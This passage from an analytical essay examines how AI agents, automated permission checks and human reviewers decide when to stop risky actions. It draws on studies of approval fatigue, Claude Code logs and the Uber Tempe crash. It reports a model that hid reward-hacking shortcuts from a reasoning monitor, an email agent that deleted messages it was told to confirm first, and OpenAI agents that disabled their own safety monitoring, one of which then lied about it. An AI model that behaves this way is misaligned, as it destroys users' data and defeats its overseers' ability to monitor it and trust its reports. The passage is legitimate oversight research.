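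Ma and colleagues classify this as gaming a performance target, but much of it seems to result from limiting the wrong quantity. The approval limit applied to each payment, while the harm depended on the total, so agents could break the cap without looking for a workaround. The same problem arises when two people each delete one of two copies of the accounts. The pressure does seem to have made matters worse by discouraging the check that would have revealed the problem. This effect is closer to Goodhart's law, although the pressure came from the agents' working conditions and the experiment involved no training.

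Ma and colleagues then had other AI agents diagnose the failure from run records and change the workflow's controls. In 20 new runs with one model, total payments never exceeded the cap, compared with 47 failures in 60 earlier runs. Twenty runs can't rule out occasional failures, but the large difference supports enforcing a shared limit in the software that handles payments, because an agent under pressure may not look up the total.

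### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

The clearest Goodhart failure in the strict sense was an accident. A model in training may take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Its written reasoning often mentions this, so developers can look for shortcuts by reading the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

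*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who counted only those terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving much better. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

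If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the harm to monitoring would have come from additional silent shortcuts.

Suppose a developer had used a stopping rule that halted the agent whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. The same rule would have missed 11.2% of the shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end, when the model's reasoning contained fewer warning signs.

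This case passes the tests for a strict Goodhart failure that the hospital's detector and the compensation limit don't clearly pass. The measure worked fairly well before the pressure began, and Google could compare the result with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts, because the quoted results for that run cover only the mentions. The accident involved one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

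A larger or smaller penalty would not have fixed the measure, because any penalty on the reasoning rewards a model for leaving the shortcut out of it. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise its models' reasoning. A developer who wants to use an agent's reasoning to decide when to stop it must also leave that reasoning unpenalised, and discourage shortcuts in other ways, such as better tests of the finished work.

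## Experiments: how well people approve and refuse

When an agent stops to ask for approval, the result depends on the person who answers. If the owner clicks "yes" to every request, the clean-up agent will delete the only copy of the accounts whether it asks or not.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

Before Anthropic replaced approval requests with an automated check as the default in Claude Code, it tested how well people answer those requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

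Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. These counts imply that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

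With refusal rates this low, asking can cost more than it saves. In the earlier example of rare dangers, the questions cost $5,445. A reviewer who refused 13.6% of the dangerous actions would save about $6,100, but one who refused 5% would save $2,250.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who could lose a month's work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and one dangerous command per session is probably more than most users see. The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often people refuse dangerous commands in their own work.

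Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. In its announcement, it doesn't say who chose the dangerous commands, or how often the check and the testers stopped harmless ones in the trial. The missing rate of false stops matters most, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The gap between the check and the testers is so wide that these flaws probably don't change which did better, but they leave the true size of the gap uncertain. Willison (2026) pointed out on his software blog that the check also let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

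Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval requests show commands but not their effects on files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in that study. Poor understanding is a less likely explanation in Anthropic's trial, where the commands were clearly dangerous. It also wouldn't explain why refusals fell as sessions went on.

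### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied similar failures for decades. In the low-prevalence effect, for example, people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

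A common explanation for missed rare targets is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner on each image, so they have a stopping threshold too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during this routine screening than when they looked for the same cancers in a session where cancer was common.

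Reducing false stops therefore saves the reviewer's time, and it may also make the reviewer more likely to notice dangerous requests, because these then make up a larger share of the total.

Attention also declines with time on a task, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* compared people monitoring for rare targets with people monitoring for frequent ones. The share of rare targets missed rose from 40% in the first block of trials to as much as 76% in the last, while the share of frequent targets missed fell from 29% to about 17%. Each block contained only two rare targets, so the single-block figures are rough, but the gap between the two conditions widened steadily.

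*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this research to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, where performance fell after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

A third mechanism, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. An agent's request for permission could influence people in a similar way, because the agent asks only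 about actions it already proposes to take.

Automated aids can still be useful on balance. *Automation* compared people's responses to the same events with and without an aid. The aid caused people to overlook some events but modestly improved their performance on the rest.

The testers in Anthropic's trial did much worse than rarity alone would predict, since people in Wolfe's experiment still found 70% of the rarest targets. But Wolfe's participants only had to find the target, while the testers were trying to complete a coding task and each request interrupted them. The conflict between finishing the task and checking requests may matter more than fatigue, and it also affects reviewers who aren't tired.

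### Rules that people set in advance

If repeated requests wear people out, one remedy is to let them decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

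One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let 8 actions through and passed 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | People | Requests per person | Overreach stopped | Time spent per person |
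|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they stopped 20 percentage points less than those who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the model-first group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

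The rules had little effect because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which postpones the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked both overreaching actions and no required ones, though participants couldn't know that when they set the rule.

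The rule-writers approved 67% of requests for overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Selection explains part of this difference, because people who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it. But even with automatic decisions included, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in the rule-writing group, so selection can't explain most of the gap. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, since rule-writers took about nine seconds per request and the others about eight. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan didn't test this.

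Not every approval in this experiment was a mistake. All 31 rule-writers who received a request to call the airport approved it, and some may have been glad of the help. Approvals are harder to defend when the rule-writers had said, before the simulated day began, that the assistant should never take that kind of action. They approved 24 of 56 such overreaching actions.

The experiment was small and had no real stakes. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, although the people assigned at random showed the same pattern.

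### Whether reviewing agents erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage outlasts a session and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. For example, an owner whose agent has done all the filing for a year may no longer know which spreadsheet is current.

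They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers use approval as a proxy for success, training will favour such plans and make careful review less likely, which would be a Goodhart failure.

The same problem could affect the stopping threshold directly. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when rushed. Software that learned from such approvals could treat those given out of fatigue as evidence of trust, and loosen its limits just as the reviewer stopped paying attention.

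The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' self-reports and on studies of people using AI for other work, such as writing essays. They present the feedback loop as a risk, not an observed effect. The decline within a session in Anthropic's trial might disappear after a night's sleep. Breaks can relieve fatigue, but people who have lost a skill need practice to regain it.

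One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise throughout a long plan. This shows that reviewing an agent's actions is harder than evaluating search results, but not that people can't learn to do it.

Their remedies change both the software and the reviewer's job. Developers could have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask them at important moments what evidence would change their mind. Developers could also present related actions in one batch. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval. That last change would remove the conflict of interest that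 Anthropic's testers faced.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers. A company could watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors, called canaries, to see who catches them. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to it too. For instance, a reviewer whose employer measures review time can leave the window open while doing something else.

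Some laboratory evidence supports using canaries. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 extra displays that contained a T, with feedback after each, improved detection on the ordinary displays without noticeably increasing false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common.

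Planting targets mainly helped people detect the kind that researchers planted most often. Canaries that wipe a disk might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a command that publishes private files. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan. Adding a delay is not a reliable substitute for planted cases. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making people wait before responding did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

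### Fewer and better requests

People may review well if they get fewer requests, and the right ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges a certain number of requests perfectly and then gets worse with each further one, until only 20% of the judgements are reliable. When that number was 50, the safest policy sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when it sent every action.

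In the simulation, stricter escalation can reduce safety, but, as Turan acknowledges, this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, which is much too optimistic judging by Anthropic's trial. Even if a designer cut requests enough to keep every reviewer as fresh as the testers were early on, the trial suggests a refusal rate of only about 17%.

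Yan's experiment also suggests that reducing the number of requests isn't enough to improve people's decisions. The model-first group received 10 requests, 7 of which concerned overreach, while the group that decided everything received 18. The model-first group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 in the other group, but refused no more of the overreach. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is a weak test of whether fewer requests prevent fatigue.

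What a request shows people may matter more than how often they are asked. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", and those who decided every action refused about 60% of the overreach. The experiment differs in too many ways from Anthropic's to compare this figure directly with Anthropic's 13.6%, but clearer wording could plausibly explain part of the gap. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may just often prefer a different approach.

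*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight that goes beyond approving single actions, including reviewing plans before the agent carries them out, letting the user change proposed actions, and warning about irreversible ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend some of the same changes, but they doubt that any interface can fully make up for long sessions or a reviewer who lacks the necessary skills. The evidence supports having the clean-up agent show the owner one short list of the files that have no other copy before it empties the recycle bin.

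### What EU law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, the people responsible must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override or reverse its actions. They must also stay alert to automation bias.

These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems covered by the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026). EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late.

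Mackworth's results suggest that telling reviewers to stay vigilant will achieve little. A company could better show that its oversight works by planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones and reporting how many of the dangerous ones its reviewers refuse, along with how many harmless requests they refuse by mistake.

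## Observation: how limits work in deployed agents

Logs of deployed agents show what people do when the files are their own, which experiments with planted dangers don't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs of interactive sessions in Claude Code and logs of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

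### What agents and users do

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation.

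Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in over 40%. Anthropic sees this as a steady accumulation of trust, but part of the difference may come from who becomes a heavy user. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day or more. People who use the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start.

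Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. But when a model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, none of the common reasons was to prevent harm. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already taken an irreversible step.

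Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A sensible threshold would produce this pattern, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have asked at the right moments. The agent most often paused to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of pauses. Only 11% were requests for approval before acting.

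*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code more often (in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (in about 3%). The two studies may differ in their users or in what they counted as a question. *SWE-chat* also found that users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, once the agent had finished its turn. So in most cases where users objected, neither they nor the agent had stopped the work.

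### Why run length says little about risk

An agent that works for 45 minutes may spend the whole time running harmless tests. Anthropic had a model rate customers' tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Many of the calls rated riskiest may have been tests or simulations, which the model could not reliably recognise.

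Run length also depends on the speed of the model. Anthropic offers a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast, so under a 45-minute limit, an agent in that mode could do work that would otherwise take nearly two hours. An agent that divides a job among subordinate agents can also do more in the same time.

Length still matters, because each further action is another chance to do harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 10 actions would have an 8% chance of including at least one, and a run of 100 would have a 55% chance. They are surely not spread evenly, since an agent that emails customers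 takes irreversible actions all day, while one that edits drafts may never take any. A cap on irreversible actions would therefore match the danger more closely than a cap on minutes.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Under the cost rule, that rate is high enough only if a mistake is at most twice as bad as stopping to ask a question. The owner of the accounts needs 99%, so short runs may reflect good judgement as much as excessive caution.

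### Calibrating an automated check

Claude Code's automated permission check shows how one company chose between false stops and missed stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check with two stages. The first immediately allows or flags each action, with instructions to flag it when in doubt. The second reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it, so it can correct the first stage's false stops but not its missed stops.

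| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees. The second comes from 52 real cases in which an agent tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The third comes from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

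Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 8,490 safe actions and miss about 7 dangerous ones. Both stages together would block about 400 safe actions and miss 17 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage therefore avoids blocking about 780 safe actions for each additional dangerous action missed.

If a false stop costs $5 and a missed stop costs $500, adding the second stage cuts the total cost from about $45,800 to $10,500. If a missed stop costs $5,000, adding it raises the total from about $75,500 to $87,000. This supports Anthropic's advice that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

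A false stop in Claude Code may cost much less than $5, because the check normally refuses the action and leaves the agent to look for another approach, without calling the user. If each false stop costs only $0.50 in time and computing, the first stage alone is slightly cheaper even when a missed stop costs $500, at about $7,500 compared with $8,700. The check should therefore be stricter when false stops cost less.

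The estimate of missed stops is also uncertain. The 17% rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that employees refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so that stage's 6.6% miss rate is probably optimistic. In the trial with 1,053 testers, the same product's check missed 11% of the planted commands, but those were clearly dangerous.

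In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the change's history, just as "tidy this folder" doesn't authorise the clean-up agent to delete the only copy of the accounts. The check's measure of consent is noisy, so moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

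OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that works alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done, and developers generally can't resume a stopped conversation. A correct stop therefore prevents less harm than one made before the action, and a false stop loses more work, so such a monitor should need stronger evidence before it stops an agent.

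### What a count of refusals measures

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the check has refused three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals, but not the session total. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says users can't change these limits.

Anthropic gives two accounts of what the count measures. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want. *Choose a permission mode* says that repeated refusals usually mean the check lacks information about the user's systems. After several refusals, Claude Code may offer to help the user describe those systems so that the check blocks fewer routine actions. The count is therefore a proxy for two problems that call for opposite responses: stopping the agent and loosening the check.

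Three refusals in a row are almost never due to chance. If the check wrongly refused 0.4% of safe actions independently, three consecutive errors would occur about once in 16 million actions. Either the agent keeps trying something dangerous or the check keeps making the same mistake. The count doesn't show which, but a person might be able to tell, which is a good reason to ask one. But that person may approve almost everything, and approving the action restarts the automated check.

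The fixed limit of 20 refusals becomes stricter as sessions get longer. At a false-stop rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 safe actions gets about two refusals, so 20 would be a strong sign that something is wrong. An agent that takes 5,000 safe actions gets 20 on average. A limit on refusals per 500 actions would avoid this problem.

The refusal limit also makes a strict check more disruptive. With the first stage alone, an agent would reach 20 false refusals after about 235 safe actions and would then have to call the user. This is a reason to keep the second stage even if a single refusal disrupts the work very little.

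In an unattended run, the agent has nobody to ask, so Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to end the run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the refused action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This keeps a few mistaken refusals from ending a long job, but it means the count no longer acts as a stopping threshold.

The number of refusals is also weak evidence that the check is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included at least one refusal, and presents this as evidence that the check was "doing real work". But if sessions averaged about 26 actions, all of them safe, a false-stop rate of 0.4% would produce roughly the same result.

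### How users loosen strict limits

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests, but this doesn't prove that they are careless. If 1 in 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the requests excessive.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were practically as broad. The share with any auto-approval rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off.

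That quarter is slightly above the break-even point in the earlier example of 1,000 files, where a strict limit became worse than a loose one once more than about one in five owners switched it off. If a quarter switched it off, owners given the strict limit would lose 5.75 files on average, compared with 5 for those given the loose limit. The comparison is rough because some people sensibly turn the checks off inside an isolated system where the agent can do little damage, and others would turn off even a loose limit.

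*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission requests separately. A developer who approves every command may still read the finished code closely. This review would catch a badly written function but not a deleted database, because an action's effects may never appear in the code.

Users can reduce interruptions without giving up the check. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends starting with a list of the organisation's own code repositories and main internal services, which resolves the most common false stops. The list gives the check better information, whereas a broad permission rule exempts many actions from the check. In the folder example, the user would tell the agent where the backups are instead of telling it to stop asking.

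Anthropic has also loosened some parts of the check and tightened others. Earlier versions blocked agents from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but the check now generally allows this. Newer versions block more kinds of bulk deletion and more ways of exposing private data. An error rate measured on one version may therefore not apply to the next.

Automatic checking also changes the agent's own threshold for stopping. Anthropic says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The February study had called such questions an important form of oversight and encouraged other developers to train models to ask them. There is a reasonable case for both positions. A question only delays the work when nobody is present to answer it, but the permission check assesses whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised and can't supply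 the detail the agent would have asked for.

### Did the automated check reduce harm?

Anthropic compared the two kinds of oversight using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

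Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checking. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, as well as on how often harm occurred. Suppose each method covered 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each group did serious harm and were flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be harmful. If they flagged 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because refused attempts looked suspicious, only 2.4% would be harmful. Automated checking would appear more than twice as safe, even though both methods had the same rate of harm.

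Selection could also have hidden part of a real benefit if the systems flagged harmless sessions more often in manual mode. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't tell these possibilities apart. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose automated checking may have had different tasks or more experience. Grading a random sample of all sessions would remove the flagging problem, and randomly assigning the mode would remove both problems.

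### What complaints miss

User complaints provide evidence about agents that doesn't depend on the companies' logs. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 cases where an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect.

In 276 of these cases (4.2%), the agent under-escalated, meaning it took a consequential action without asking. In 81 (1.2%), it over-escalated, meaning it asked needlessly. In the largest category, with 1,017 cases (15.4%), the agent kept running without making progress. One user reported that an agent had tried to stop itself 294 times. Caps on turns and spending address this failure directly.

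The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't mean that agents failed to ask in 4.2% of tasks. Complaints about missed stops outnumber complaints about false ones by 276 to 81, but that doesn't show that missed stops are more common. The ratio is somewhat surprising, because false stops are much easier to notice. However, the 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated needless questions as one of the mildest failures, at 1.93 out of 5 for severity. Few people post about an extra click, and they can change a setting instead. The quarter of sessions that start with the checks off is probably a better sign of annoyance than the 81 posts.

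When an agent fails to stop where it should, the failure can go unreported because nobody notices it. Survey respondents expected the more severe of 23 types of failure to be harder to notice. They considered acting without permission both severe and hard to notice.

The survey confirms that complaints are a poor guide to frequency, since how often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many participants had experienced it. Memory was little better, as participants asked to describe a failure without prompting mentioned only 14 of the 23 types, but at least one person recognised each type from experience after reading an example. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the survey's estimates are also rough.

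### When the limit is an instruction

Participants who had experienced a failure most often suggested changing the agent's instructions (36% of their suggestions). Two incidents in 2026 show why an instruction can be a weak limit.

In February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an email agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting. She had tried it on a small test inbox before giving it her full one (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The agent began deleting her email without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

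The likely cause was compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can handle at once. The shortened version can leave out an instruction. A small inbox wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the conversation never became long enough to need shortening. Nothing suggests that the agent had learned to avoid the limit, so this was probably not a Goodhart failure.

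One person's account can't show how often this happens, but the weakness isn't unique to OpenClaw. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's permission check can also lose a limit stated only in conversation, and recommends a separate rule that the software enforces. Yue's attempts to intervene also failed, so a designer should test both the threshold and the stop button on a job as long as the real one.

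In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had not done so. The misreading of instructions resembles the most common error in Claude Code's permission check, which is to treat an instruction about one thing as consent to another.

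OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. An overzealous agent should remove any component that seems to conflict with its instructions, while an agent that tends to evade monitoring should remove monitors more often than other components. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving agents equally ambiguous instructions about monitors and other components. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. In either case, the false denial shows that a designer can't rely on an agent's own report of whether its limits are still in place.

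## Observation: stopping rules in vehicles, markets and purchasing

Investigators and economists with no product to sell have studied stopping rules in vehicles, financial markets and government purchasing, so this evidence avoids a conflict of interest that weakens AI companies' own logs.

### A one-second delay in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the car's braking rule in detail.

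Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for a danger that didn't exist. They limited how hard the system could brake (7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g) and how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the danger and looked for another path. The operator in the driver's seat could also take over during that second. Afterwards, the system braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

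| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The label changes repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system recognises an emergency, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | The delay ends, the alert sounds and the system starts to slow the car |
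| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The system lost more than four seconds because its measure of danger was poor. Each time it changed the woman's label, it discarded the record of her movements. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross where there was no crosswalk.

The delay then took 1.0 of the remaining 1.2 seconds. Waiting one second does little harm when a collision is five seconds away, but a delay to check for false alarms should get shorter as the time to act runs out.

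Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her, because Uber also limited how hard the car could brake. The car travelled about 22 metres in those last 1.2 seconds. If it had started braking immediately but kept to Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, leaving almost no room for any lag in the brakes.

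Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps, and had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. The system did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before impact. She looked up about one second before impact and took nearly all of that second to start steering. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because of her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors.

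Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its braking system on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but its results support having a separate check that doesn't share the main system's mistakes.

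The worry about false alarms was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. After the fatal crash, Uber removed the delay in stages and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph.

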